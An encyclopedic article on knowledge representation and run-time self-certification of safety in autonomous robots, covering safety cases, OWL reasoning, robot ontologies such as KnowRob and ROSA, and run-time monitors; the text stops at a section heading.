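# Knowledge representation and the self-certification of safety in autonomous robots

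## Robots, ontologies and safety certification

An autonomous robot makes decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each step. Such robots work in transport, logistics, farming and health care, often close to people. Before one goes into service, somebody has to judge whether that particular machine, running particular software, is safe enough for a particular use. Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with writing information down so that a program can draw conclusions from it. In *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy*, Aguado, Gomez and colleagues (2024) describe robots that use such information while they work, to reason about their surroundings, their own design and their mission. A description of these things that a program can reason from is called a semantic model. If the model also covered the limits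 of the robot's approval, the robot could in principle check whether it was still within them.

Such a check is needed because a robot can leave those limits without anyone deciding that it should. Brake pads wear, so a machine that stopped within half a metre on the test track may need seventy centimetres a year later. Dust on a lens shortens the range at which the camera can pick out a person. A software update may replace the route planner that the assessors examined. Even an unchanged robot can leave its limits if its owner moves it from a dry concrete hall to a wet steel walkway. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, give degraded sensors, unforeseen environments and changing human behaviour as reasons why assurances from the design stage may no longer hold after deployment, and conclude that reliability is not "a one-time certification outcome". Their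 article is a research agenda that grew out of a workshop programme, and it gives no figures on how often approved robots leave their limits.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers use "reliability" and "safety" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Reliability therefore depends on which requirements and conditions are specified. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. They did what their specification required, but that was not enough to prevent the accident.

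Reliability and safety are distinct properties of a robot. A robot that photographs every valve in a chemical plant each night is reliable but unsafe if it finishes every round on schedule and takes a corner at full speed whether or not anyone is standing there. If it instead stops whenever its camera picks up a shadow and returns with half the photographs, it is unreliable but safe, as long as standing still harms nobody. Designers often have to trade one property against the other, because a robot that switches to a harmless state whenever it is uncertain will leave more of its work undone.

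A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a heavy robot moving fast within reach of a person. It can exist even when no part is broken. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software treated these signals as a sign of landing, as its engineers had been told such signals would be, and shut the engines down too early, causing the craft to crash. The legs and the software both performed correctly, so more reliable legs would not have prevented the crash.

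Nobody can therefore establish that a robot is safe by inspecting its components one at a time. Dulac and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system in its environment, since a component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. The robot on the wet walkway is an example. Some definitions of reliability are so broad that it becomes hard to distinguish from safety. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) considers software reliable to the extent that it makes good decisions in all situations, which includes breaking a rule to avoid a crash. The narrower sense is more useful for certification because it makes clear that a record of completed tasks is not evidence about harm.

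### What a certificate records

Regulations are the rules, policies and laws through which a recognised authority tries to ensure that people design and operate systems safely. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with these regulations. Fisher and colleagues, who give these definitions, add that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, with guidance on how to show compliance. ISO 13482, for example, sets out safety requirements for personal care robots. Standards may also cover subjects other than safety, such as vocabulary. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, describes certification from the engineer's side, as a process that often involves verifying a system against a regulator's essential requirements. "Self-certifying" in the title refers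 to the system's own checks, not to a manufacturer's declaration of compliance.

Assessors receive much of the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for autonomous systems. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and two branches of argument support that claim. The first covers operation inside a defined context and has to show that the developers have identified the hazardous scenarios and sufficiently mitigated all of them. The second covers operation outside that context, whether a human operator has taken over or the robot has strayed. For the valve robot, the first branch would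 cover the canteen corner, and the second would cover a night when someone leaves a door open and the robot rolls out into the yard.

This argument depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", which the template does not define. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition exists and take it as an input. They explain that it is hard to define because people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous machine as from an equivalent one under human control, and because autonomy brings new risks that somebody has to weigh against its benefits. Dulac and colleagues call the question of how much risk is acceptable "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can inform the answer, but it has to come from moral and political judgement. Their example is the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components, including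 those with a backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. At any time it flew with over 3,000 waivers, each permitting flight despite an unresolved potential problem.

A certificate therefore records that a competent body found, on a certain date and from the evidence it had, that a system met requirements based on a view of acceptable risk. It does not prove that no accident will happen. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to certify autonomous robots, and they recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check software. These methods can show that a model of the robot meets a requirement in every case the model allows. They cannot check requirements that nobody wrote down, and a program can correctly satisfy the wrong requirement, as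 the Mars lander's did.

The activities in the York guidance all take place before deployment. Its safety claim extends to the system's whole operational life, but managing safety in operation is outside its scope.

### A small ontology

An ontology is a semantic model written in formal logic, usually in OWL, the Web Ontology Language. OWL is based on description logic, a family of languages whose expressive power is limited so that a program can always determine, in finite time, whether a statement follows from others. Five statements about an inspection robot, R3, show how this works.

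| Part of the ontology | Statement | In description logic |
|---|---|---|
| Class axiom 1 | Every pipe crawler is an inspection robot. | PipeCrawler ⊑ InspectionRobot |
| Class axiom 2 | Every inspection robot with a cracked housing is barred from gas areas. | InspectionRobot ⊓ ∃hasPart.CrackedHousing ⊑ BarredFromGas |
| Class axiom 3 | Nothing is both barred from gas areas and cleared for them. | BarredFromGas ⊓ ClearedForGas ⊑ ⊥ |
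| Fact 1 | R3 is a pipe crawler. | PipeCrawler(R3) |
| Fact 2 | R3 has a cracked housing. | (∃hasPart.CrackedHousing)(R3) |

The sign ⊑ means that everything in the class on its left also belongs to the class on its right. ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "at least one", and ⊥ is the class with no members. The class axioms, which logicians call the TBox, hold for every robot and seldom change. The fact base, or ABox, describes particular things at a particular moment, and on a working robot it may change every second. Usage varies. In *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs*, Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) use "ontology" only for the class definitions and call the store of facts a knowledge graph.

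A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from such statements. It derives from Fact 1 and Class axiom 1 that R3 is an inspection robot. It then uses Fact 2 and Class axiom 2 to derive that R3 is barred from gas areas, although nobody entered that conclusion or programmed a rule about R3.

Now suppose a technician copies the statement "R3 is cleared for gas areas" from the robot's approval papers into the fact base. Under class axiom 3, a robot can't be both barred and cleared, so the reasoner reports a contradiction. It can identify the conflicting statements but can't determine which of them is false. The approval may be out of date, or the crack detector may be faulty, and someone has to inspect the housing to find out. Until someone removes one of the conflicting statements, the ontology is also useless for anything else, because in standard logic every statement follows from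 a contradiction.

How a reasoner treats missing information matters a great deal for safety. Without the technician's line and Fact 2, the fact base in the same example contains nothing about the housing, so an OWL reasoner can derive neither that R3 is barred from gas areas nor that it is not. OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the fact base is unknown, not false. Prolog, an older logic programming language that many robot systems use, makes the closed-world assumption, under which whatever the program cannot derive counts as false. A Prolog program would therefore conclude that R3 is not barred. The closed-world assumption works well for a railway timetable, where a train that is not listed does not run, but much less well for a robot whose crack detector has come unplugged, because the program would treat the missing reading as a sign that the housing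 is sound.

The open-world assumption can also hide missing data. If an engineer adds the further axiom "every inspection robot has a working brake" but leaves R3's brake out of the fact base, the reasoner reports no inconsistency. It concludes that R3 has a working brake which nobody has recorded. To find the gap, the engineer has to add a separate check that treats the record as complete. The logic also does not determine whether the robot should stop, slow down or carry on when the answer to a safety question is "unknown", so the designer has to decide that beforehand.

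### Existing robot ontologies

Developers usually take general terms such as object, event and part from an upper-level ontology, add a shared vocabulary for robotics, and then describe their own machine. IEEE (2015), the engineers' professional association, published such a vocabulary as standard 1872. Its core, CORA, defines general terms such as robot, robot part and robotic system. Aguado and colleagues point out that CORA gives only necessary conditions for ambiguous terms. A reasoner can therefore infer more about something already labelled a robot, but cannot recognise an unlabelled machine as one. The standard became inactive in March 2026, as IEEE standards routinely do after ten years without revision. IEEE has had a project to replace it since September 2025. Two related standards are active. IEEE (2022) extends the vocabulary to autonomous robots in standard 1872.2, although *A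 Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (2022) noted at the time that the full ontology was not public. IEEE (2024) covers the description of tasks in standard 1872.1. IEEE's *Standard for Ontology Reasoning on Multiple Robots* is still a project, authorised in June 2026.

Unlike the IEEE standards, which are vocabularies, KnowRob is a working system. *KnowRob 2.0* (Beetz, Beßler and colleagues) describes a core ontology of robots with their parts and capabilities, objects, tasks and situations, which a robot queries as it acts. For example, a robot about to empty a cup can query how to pick it up and get back a hand position and a grip force. Many of the facts are computed only when queried. An object counts as reachable if the motion planner finds a collision-free path to it, and the robot's position can be just the most probable of the many that its localisation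 software considers. This is convenient for planning, but a safety rule that uses the position as a plain fact has no access to its uncertainty.

KnowRob's documentation describes two more features that bear on safety. Every fact has a time span, so "R3 has a cracked housing" can hold only until the repair. The system also combines several reasoners, including an OWL reasoner that the documentation labels incomplete, so it can miss valid conclusions, including contradictions. The KnowRob code is public, and research groups still build on it. Nguyen and colleagues used it to answer queries for a table-setting task, and *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) used it to load OWL ontologies into Prolog and compare plans there. *A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (2025) argues that KnowRob's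 complex syntax makes its knowledge base hard to maintain and extend, though that paper promotes language models as another way to build one.

These frameworks provide terms for robots, tasks and surroundings. Their stated scope does not include the limits under which a regulator approved a given machine, so a developer would have to add them. In *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration*, Osmani (2026) reviews the ISO and IEEE standards and a service-robot ontology from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. He finds that they can be used to check whether a description is well formed, but offer no general test of whether a robot service is still the same admissible service after a repair or a move to different hardware. Even with the approval limits added, every statement about R3 could be consistent after a mechanic fits a new housing of another make, whether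 or not an assessor has examined the robot in that form.

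## What it means for a robot to certify itself

Robots that inspect oil rigs, offshore wind farms and nuclear reactors work where no supervisor can stand beside them. In *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation*, a one-page letter to *Nature*, Robu, Flynn and Lane (2018) proposed that such robots should have to certify their own safe operation. They were concerned that a robot that learns and adapts to its surroundings could misunderstand them or learn a risky way of working, and then damage itself or the equipment it was inspecting. They wanted the robot to check data collected during the task against its mission plan, with minimal input from human operators.

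A mission plan is a poor measure of safety, though. The valve robot may be following its plan exactly when it takes the canteen corner at full speed, and a robot that swerves round a dropped toolbox has left its plan for a good reason. A safety check needs a separate statement of the robot's limits, which Robu and colleagues do not describe.

Two other papers from 2018 explain what self-certification means. Robu and Flynn wrote both with Michael Fisher's group in Liverpool, as part of a British research programme on robots for inspecting offshore equipment. In *Certification of Safe and Trusted Robotic Inspection of Assets*, Dinmohammadi, Flynn and colleagues cite the letter and call a model of the robot and a model of its safety limits "vital for self-certification". Fisher and colleagues give the fuller account in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. They define self-certification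 as techniques for assessing whether a system "remains within the bounds under which it was certified". They propose an architecture and leave building and deploying such robots to future work.

### Declaring, checking and approving

"Self-certification" already had a legal meaning: a manufacturer's declaration that its product complies with the regulations. The law determines which products a manufacturer may certify this way. In run-time self-certification, the robot instead checks repeatedly, while it works, whether the conditions of its approval still hold. It cannot decide what those conditions are. A robot that approved itself would, on finding that it had left its limits, also decide that the new conditions were acceptable.

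Suppose the valve robot is approved only for dry floors and rolls onto a wet steel walkway. The manufacturer's declaration, signed a year earlier, does not change. A robot with a run-time check detects the water, concludes that it is outside its limits and stops. A self-approving robot would measure its grip, calculate a longer braking distance and continue at half speed. If the assessors had already approved a rule for wet floors, the same slow crossing would be ordinary run-time checking. The difference is whether the assessors or the robot accepted the risk of driving on wet steel, however good the robot's calculation is.

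Fisher and colleagues use self-certification to mean a run-time check. The robot should notice when it is leaving its limits, or is in danger of doing so, and act to stop matters getting worse. They do not claim that it can approve itself: "we do not expect the system to be able to re-certify itself". They also present their term as a natural extension of the legal one, which refers to a manufacturer's declaration, and write that the robot effectively certifies itself on the manufacturer's behalf, but their own definition does not support this. A declaration asserts that the product meets the rules, whereas a robot's report that it is still within its limits assumes that the product meets them.

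Later work uses the term even more loosely. *A Review* (2021), a survey of robotics in offshore wind, uses "self-certification" for robots that monitor their own health with an ontology and recommend decisions when they detect a fault. Health is only part of safety, since the valve robot may have no faults and still be unsafe on the wet walkway.

### Four models and an agent

The architecture of Fisher and colleagues consists of four models and a component that makes decisions. One of the four, the safety model, comes from the certification process. Engineers take the assumptions, expectations and mitigations in a safety case, such as the strongest wind in which a drone may fly, and put them into a form that software can query. Dinmohammadi and colleagues describe one possible part of this model, a set of risk maps that engineers compute in advance for a range of wind speeds, wind directions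 and structures. The drone would carry these maps because the turbulence behind an oil rig or a wind turbine depends on the wind, and calculating the danger with the drone's own computer would take too much processing power.

The self model describes the robot's components, how they fit together and how each should behave. If a sensor should deliver twenty readings a second and delivers only ten, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because its readings are wrong but still arrive at the expected rate. To detect that fault, the robot needs a self model that also describes plausible readings. The model must also include forecasts of wear, such as the capacity a battery loses with use.

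The task model lists the robot's goals and schedule. The planner combines it with the models of the robot's abilities and safety limits, so that a planned inspection stays within both. The interaction model covers how the robot deals with operators, inspectors and other people, including what information it must give them and how it should explain its decisions.

The deciding component, or agent, makes the choices that a pilot or operator would otherwise make. Fisher and colleagues want it to work with explicit beliefs and goals, so that engineers can see why it chose an action and can prove that it will choose correctly given what it believes. The reasons can matter to an assessor because actions that look the same from outside can have different causes. In their 2020 framework for certification, Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because its belief about the speed limit is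 wrong with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident.

During operation these parts work in a cycle:

1. Health monitoring updates the self model.
2. Run-time monitors, which engineers derive from the safety model, compare the robot's behaviour and condition with each requirement.
3. A monitor that finds a breach sends a message to the agent.
4. The agent consults the self model and the task model to see what the robot can still do and what remains to be done.
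5. The agent carries on, changes the mission or stops, and informs the operator in the way the interaction model prescribes.

Fisher and colleagues expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents and extracting requirements from them automatically would be extremely complex. Engineers have to capture every key constraint without overloading the robot's computer. To test the whole design, Fisher and colleagues suggested a model of the environment in which any subsystem can fail at any time. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, would then search for a failure that the robot handles unsafely.

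### The drone with a broken antenna

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a drone that must send its flight status to the operator at least once a second. In temporal logic, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic, the requirement is:

□♦≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The sign □ means "always" and ♦≤1 means "at some point within the next second". The self model contains a statement about the antenna:

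working(antenna) ⇔ (send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user))

Here ⇔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". The antenna works if and only if the drone can send information to the user and receive information from the user.

The health monitors now report damage, and the agent adopts the belief that the antenna is not working. According to Fisher and colleagues, a run-time monitor infers from this that the drone cannot send. It infers further that the status requirement can never hold, and reports a safety-critical communication failure. But the inference that the drone cannot send does not follow. If a working antenna requires two abilities, a broken one shows only that at least one of them is missing:

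¬working(antenna) ⇒ (¬send(x, user) ∨ ¬receive(y, user))

The sign ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "implies" and ∨ means "or". There are four possible combinations.

| Drone can send | Drone can receive | Antenna "works" | Drone can report its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The antenna counts as broken in three of the rows, and in one of these the drone can still meet the requirement. Fisher and colleagues consider this case, in which the agent may find that the antenna has lost only its ability to receive, so the drone can satisfy the safety constraint by sending alone. The agent is then correcting an unjustified conclusion by the monitor.

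The two statements don't establish whether the drone can send. The drone could ask the ground station to acknowledge a test message, but the lack of a reply would be consistent with all three kinds of broken antenna, because a drone with a dead receiver can't receive the acknowledgment. A better self model would have separate statements for sending and receiving, with a health report on each.

Even if the transmitter is dead, the monitor infers too much. A drone that cannot send now may be able to send later, and if it recovers within the second, it has broken no rule. The formula also makes the antenna's status depend on the abilities of the whole drone. If the drone has a spare radio that can send and receive, the right-hand side is true, so the self model implies that the broken antenna works, which contradicts the health report. Yet the agent needs to find remedies like a spare radio.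 In the example, it searches the self model for another way to continue safely, perhaps by reconfiguring software, and makes an emergency landing if no remedy is available.

With the receive-only fault, a drone can still send, so it meets the status requirement even though it cannot receive commands from the ground. Whether it should keep flying depends on whether its models also require it to be able to receive, and the example includes no such requirement. These mistakes are easy to fix, but specialists in formal verification made them in two lines of logic, and a real robot's models would be far longer.

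### Moving part of certification to run time

The idea of doing part of the certification during operation is older than the *Nature* letter. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) discussed systems that configure themselves at installation or while running. The configuration data for an aircraft's shared computers could run to 50,000 lines, and the number of possible configurations makes testing very difficult. A check just before start-up has to consider only the configuration that is about to run. Rushby therefore proposed moving to run time the parts of the certification case that consist of automated calculation rather than human judgement.

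A year later Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, explained where the run-time checks should come from. The source is the assurance case, a safety case generalised to cover other critical properties such as security. Rushby writes its elements as theorems of the form:

A1, …, An, S ⊢ R

A robot that certifies itself relies on a proof that a requirement R follows from a description S of the system and assumptions A1 to An. If R requires a drone to report its status, one assumption is that its transmitter works. Each assumption could be monitored at run time. When one is false, the proof of R no longer applies, but R may still hold. Rushby therefore notes that a violated assumption does not necessarily mean that failure is near. A suitable response may range from a log entry to an immediate repair.

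A monitor cannot check some assumptions directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, and its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be faulty. Checking that assumption directly was not feasible, because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty. Rushby suggests adding monitors that raise an alarm when software behaves differently from how it behaved in testing.

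A monitor also needs requirements that can fail at a definite moment. "The pumps run at least once an hour" fails when an hour passes without pumping, but "the pumps will eventually move fuel" never fails, because the pumps might always start later. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because commands never reached its fuel pumps, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The one-second deadline in the drone's status requirement also sets a definite moment of failure.

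Like Fisher and colleagues, Rushby does not want run-time methods to replace approval before deployment, but the 2007 paper comes closer to self-approval. It describes components that publish models of their own behaviour, and software that uses these models to work out at run time how the components should interact. The software could also issue a certificate, meaning a proof that another program can check. Assessors would have examined the models and the method for combining them, but not the resulting system. Rushby recognises that a faulty component may publish a faulty model and suggests redundancy as one defence. If each sensor publishes a range in which the true value should lie, three sensors can yield a correct range even when one is wrong.

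*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) takes up Rushby's proposal for robots that learn from human demonstrations. These robots' behaviour becomes final only after deployment, so at least part of the certification has to happen then. Robu and colleagues were concerned about the same kind of adaptive robot.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a design for self-driving cars in which the main software offers evidence, called a certificate, while driving, and a small, trusted monitor checks it. The design relies on checking a solution, which is often much easier than finding one. For example, confirming that a proposed path is clear is easier than planning a route through traffic. Engineers settle the form of the certificate, and the argument that a successful check ensures safety, before the car goes on the road, so the car cannot approve itself for anything new.

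### Revising the limits

Someone still has to decide what happens when experience shows that the limits are too tight or too loose. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) give this job to designers and regulators. The paper defines dynamic certification as repeatedly revising which uses are permitted in which contexts, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. Engineers test the system first in the laboratory, then in real surroundings under close control, where they deliberately look for hard cases, and finally in supervised ordinary use. At any stage, they may return to an earlier one because of what they learn. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to how the US Food and Drug Administration first approves a drug for restricted uses and widens the approval as evidence accumulates.

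One example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link, and so might land on a delivery robot below. The drone loses the link with probability p1 and, once grounded, regains it with probability p2. In a simplified grid model that assumes p1 and p2 are equal, the drone delivers its parcel without landing on the robot at least about 93% of the time. The remaining 7% may include parcels that never arrive as well as landings on the robot. If tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designers return to the model. They might allow flights only where p1 is at most 0.15, a limit that a suburb may meet but a city full of concrete buildings may not. They could also add signal towers or use a more reliable radio.

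A drone could check that limit during flight, but only by estimating p1. If it has lost the link on three of its last twenty moves, the best estimate is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.38.

Dynamic certification complements the robot's own check. When the robot reports that it has left its limits, people decide whether to change those limits. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues plan such a connection in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), where a failed run-time check would reopen the corresponding claim in the safety argument. The paper implements only the part of the framework that precedes deployment.

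### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the case for run-time self-certification has five premises and a conclusion.

1. **The original approval was sound.** A robot that stays within its approved limits is acceptably safe.
2. **The safety model captures those limits.** Whenever the robot is outside them, it violates at least one condition in the model.
3. **The robot's facts are right.** Its fact base agrees with the actual state of the robot and its surroundings at the time of the check.
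4. **The reasoning is sound and fast enough.** The check reports "within limits" only if this follows from the facts and the safety model, and it delivers its result in time to prevent harm.
5. **A safe response exists.** If the check finds a breach or gives no answer, the robot can reach a safe state.

Conclusion: at any time, the robot is either within its limits and acceptably safe, or on its way to a safe state.

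If the check reports "within limits", premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that the report is true, and premise 1 then implies that the robot is acceptably safe. In every other case, premise 5 applies. The false alarm in the antenna example may ground a drone that could have flown on, but the conclusion still holds as long as the landing is safe. After a missed breach, however, the robot continues to operate outside its limits and the conclusion is false.

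Premise 1 concerns work that the assessors finished before the robot entered service. Fisher and colleagues note that current practice at this stage often assumes that the hazards are finite in number, that people can identify them beforehand and that they will not change over the system's life. "Acceptably safe" can be a very demanding standard. In aviation, a typical target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in 10⁹ flight hours. Rushby derives this number from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these hundred conditions should occur during the life of the fleet, each condition may occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours. Rushby adds that nobody can accurately measure or predict failure rates below about one in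 a thousand for systems that depend heavily on software.

Premise 2 is that everything the approval depended on has a counterpart in the safety model, including assumptions the assessors thought too obvious to write down. How much the model must include depends on the robot. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that many deployed systems are reliable only within carefully defined conditions. One of their examples is a maintenance robot for a fenced solar farm, whose limits should be much easier to write down than those of a car in city traffic.

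Premise 3 covers the robot's surroundings as well as its own parts, and it requires the fact base to record missing readings as unknown. Premise 4 sets a time limit that depends on the situation. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres a second and waits 400 milliseconds for a result travels 60 centimetres before it starts to brake.

Premise 5 is that the robot can respond safely with whatever equipment still works. The valve robot may only need to stand still, but a drone has to land somewhere. *Planning to Stop* (2026) makes the response part of the robot's motion plan, whose certificate also covers an emergency braking manoeuvre. The guarantee applies to the real robot only if its actual motion stays within the calculated bounds, it makes progress in finite time and its controller does what the certificate specifies. Under those conditions the robot can abandon the plan safely, although it may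 then never reach its destination.

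## Models of a robot's own capabilities and faults

A robot that detects a fault has to respond with the parts that still work, so it needs a record of what those parts allow it to do. In the four-model architecture for self-certification, the self model holds that record. It has to link parts to the capabilities that depend on them, not just list them, because when a thruster fails on an underwater robot, for example, the planner has to work out whether the robot can still hold its position against a current.

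### From parts to capabilities

The Semantic Robot Description Language (SRDL), an extension of KnowRob, links a robot's actions to the capabilities and components they require. SRDL imports the robot's hardware from a URDF file, a standard description of a robot's rigid parts and joints. The developer adds software components and states which components and other capabilities each capability depends on. Before the robot starts an action, a Prolog query follows these dependencies and checks whether the robot has everything the action needs and, if not, what is missing.

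SRDL starts from an action and looks for the parts. Dussard, Sarthou and Clodic (2023), in *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities*, start from the parts and let the reasoner derive every capability they make possible. In simplified form, their definition of the ability to locate objects is:

ObjectLocalisation ≡ ∃hasComponent.Camera ⊓ ∃hasComponent.ObjectTracker

The sign ≡ means that the two classes have the same members. Anything with a camera and an object-tracking program can therefore locate objects, and nobody has to enter that fact for each robot. The relation hasComponent is transitive, so a camera in the robot's head also counts as a component of the robot. One capability can require another. For example, to point at an object, a robot needs a hand and the ability to locate the object.

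Suppose the camera breaks. Adding "the camera is broken" to the fact base would still leave the robot classified as able to locate objects, because a broken camera is still a camera and description logic never withdraws a conclusion when a fact is added. Deleting the camera from the fact base would make the self model wrong about the robot's hardware. A better definition of the capability requires a *working* camera and a *running* tracker. The health monitor then has to keep renewing the statement that the camera works, and remove it when the evidence stops. Without that statement, the reasoner can no longer derive the capability, but under the open-world assumption it can't derive that the capability is missing either. The planner must therefore treat any capability the reasoner cannot derive as unavailable.

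Dussard and colleagues leave this step to future work. They propose that when a program crashes, the robot should lose every capability that depends on it, and that hardware failures could have the same effect. The capabilities in their model also describe the robot in a neutral situation, so a robot with a gripper counts as able to grasp even if the object is too heavy for its arm or the gripper is already full. A safety check on the valve robot needs a more specific capability than "can brake", such as "can stop within half a metre from its present speed on this floor", which a monitor can compare with a limit.

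### Reconfiguring after a failure

Some robots can rearrange their own software when a part fails. The Teleological and Ontological Model for Autonomous Systems (TOMASys) is an ontology for this purpose. It separates a function, such as navigation, from the function designs that can perform it. One design might navigate by camera and another by lidar, a laser scanner that also works in the dark.

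*Runtime Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Autonomous Robots with Metaplan* (2023) explains how a robot uses the model. The developer describes the functions, designs and components in advance. During operation, an "objective" records that the robot currently needs a function, and a "function grounding" represents the function as the robot is currently performing it. If a measured quality fails its requirement, a rule marks the grounding as in error, and the robot looks for another design. *MROS* (2020) implements this for robots that run ROS, the most widely used robot software framework. It writes the model in OWL and the adaptation rules in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds if-then rules to OWL. The control program, Metacontrol, repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and executes. According to *MROS* (2023), a later paper on the framework, developers need to write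 only the design-time part of the model.

TOMASys does not record which functions an action needs. Metacontrol can replace a failed navigation design, but if no design is left, it can't infer that the robot has to stop inspecting a pipeline. *ROSA* (Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues, 2025) records this. An action requires functions, a function has one or more designs, and a design uses components. When a component fails, rules mark the designs that need it as unfeasible. If a required function then has no usable design, the action becomes unfeasible too, and the task planner has to choose another. Measured conditions can also make actions unfeasible. In the paper's example, an underwater robot whose battery falls below 25% can neither search for the pipeline nor inspect it, so its only remaining action is to recharge.

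Rezende Silva and colleagues compared ROSA with other controllers in a simulated pipeline inspection, running each 100 times. One alternative was a behaviour tree, a fixed tree of checks and actions that a programmer writes for a particular task.

| Controller | Mean time to find the pipeline (s) | Mean length inspected (m) | Mean reaction to a thruster failure (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174.75 | 33.20 | – |
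| Behaviour tree | 84.09 | 62.70 | 0.08 |
| Metacontrol | 89.24 | 60.57 | 1.55 |
| ROSA | 85.11 | 60.76 | 1.24 |

All three controllers did far better than no controller. They differed from one another by only about two metres of pipeline, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 8 to 11 metres between runs. ROSA's advantage is easier maintenance. To handle the low battery, the developers only had to add a recharging action and two constraints to the model.

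ROSA took 1.24 seconds to react to a thruster failure, about fifteen times as long as the behaviour tree. The delay hardly matters for a robot following a pipeline, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel almost two metres in that time. Near people, a faster mechanism would have to stop the robot before the reasoner worked out what the robot could still do. ROSA also selects the feasible design to which the developer gave the highest priority, whether or not an assessor has examined it. A robot that certifies itself could therefore use this method only if every design on its list had been approved.

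*Can I do it?* (Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues, 2024) criticises TOMASys, which Hernandez-Corbato helped to develop, for treating a component as either available or unavailable and for ignoring conditions outside the robot. The version of TOMASys in the Metaplan paper partly answers this criticism by including attributes of the environment. Sijs and colleagues want the robot to predict how well each option would work. In their example, a robot searching a house for people can look with its camera, or call out and listen for a reply. Poor light and visibility reduce the accuracy of the camera search to 30%, compared with 60% for listening. A model that records only availability would treat the two options as equally good.

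### Seven relations and a state machine for each part

All of this assumes that the robot knows which part has failed. Often it has only a symptom, such as a high temperature, with several possible causes. *Reliability and Safety of Autonomous Systems Based on Semantic Modelling for Self-Certification* (Zaki, Dunnigan and colleagues, 2021) presents an ontology for finding the cause while the robot is working. Robu and Flynn, who had called for self-certifying robots in *Nature*, are co-authors. The paper argues that KnowRob cannot diagnose or predict faults, and that SRDL's relations, such as "depends on", are too limited to do so. It defines seven types of relation instead. The examples in the table are illustrations.

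| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Causality | A stuck wheel causes a high temperature in the motor. |
| Implication | If the battery is flat, the motor is off. |
| Prevention | A tripped fuse prevents the motor from starting. |
| Hierarchy | The drive system is above the motor. |
| Composition (strong association) | The motor is composed of a rotor and a stator. |
| Aggregation (weak association) | The robot is grouped with its charging station. |
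| Optional part | A radar is an optional part of the robot. |

A statement of causality, implication or prevention can include a modal verb that shows how certain it is. From most to least certain, the verbs are "must" (absolutely certain), "would" (really certain), "should" (very likely), "might" or "may" (possible) and "could" (less possible). An engineer who is unsure whether a hot motor driver heats the motor can write that the driver "might cause" a high temperature in the motor.

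Each critical component also has a state machine, a set of states and the events that move the component between them. Zaki and colleagues distinguish three kinds of state. Sensed states, such as "high temperature", depend on live readings. Normal states, such as "ready", come from datasheets, which may specify that a component takes five seconds to warm up. Possible states, such as "broken" or "ageing", come from experience and historical data. The wheel has no sensor, so its state machine has only normal and possible states. An eighth relation, "transit", describes changes between states, as in "s1 transit-after-5-s-to s2".

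Causal relations then join the state machines to one another. "High temperature" in the motor driver, the electronics that supply the motor with current, is linked to "high temperature" in the motor. So is the wheel's "stuck" state. SWRL rules determine which state each component is in by comparing live data with reference values, usually from the datasheet. A simplified rule for the motor is:

liveTemperature(motor, t) ∧ referenceTemperature(motor, r) ∧ t > r ⇒ HighTemperature(motor)

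### The overheating motor

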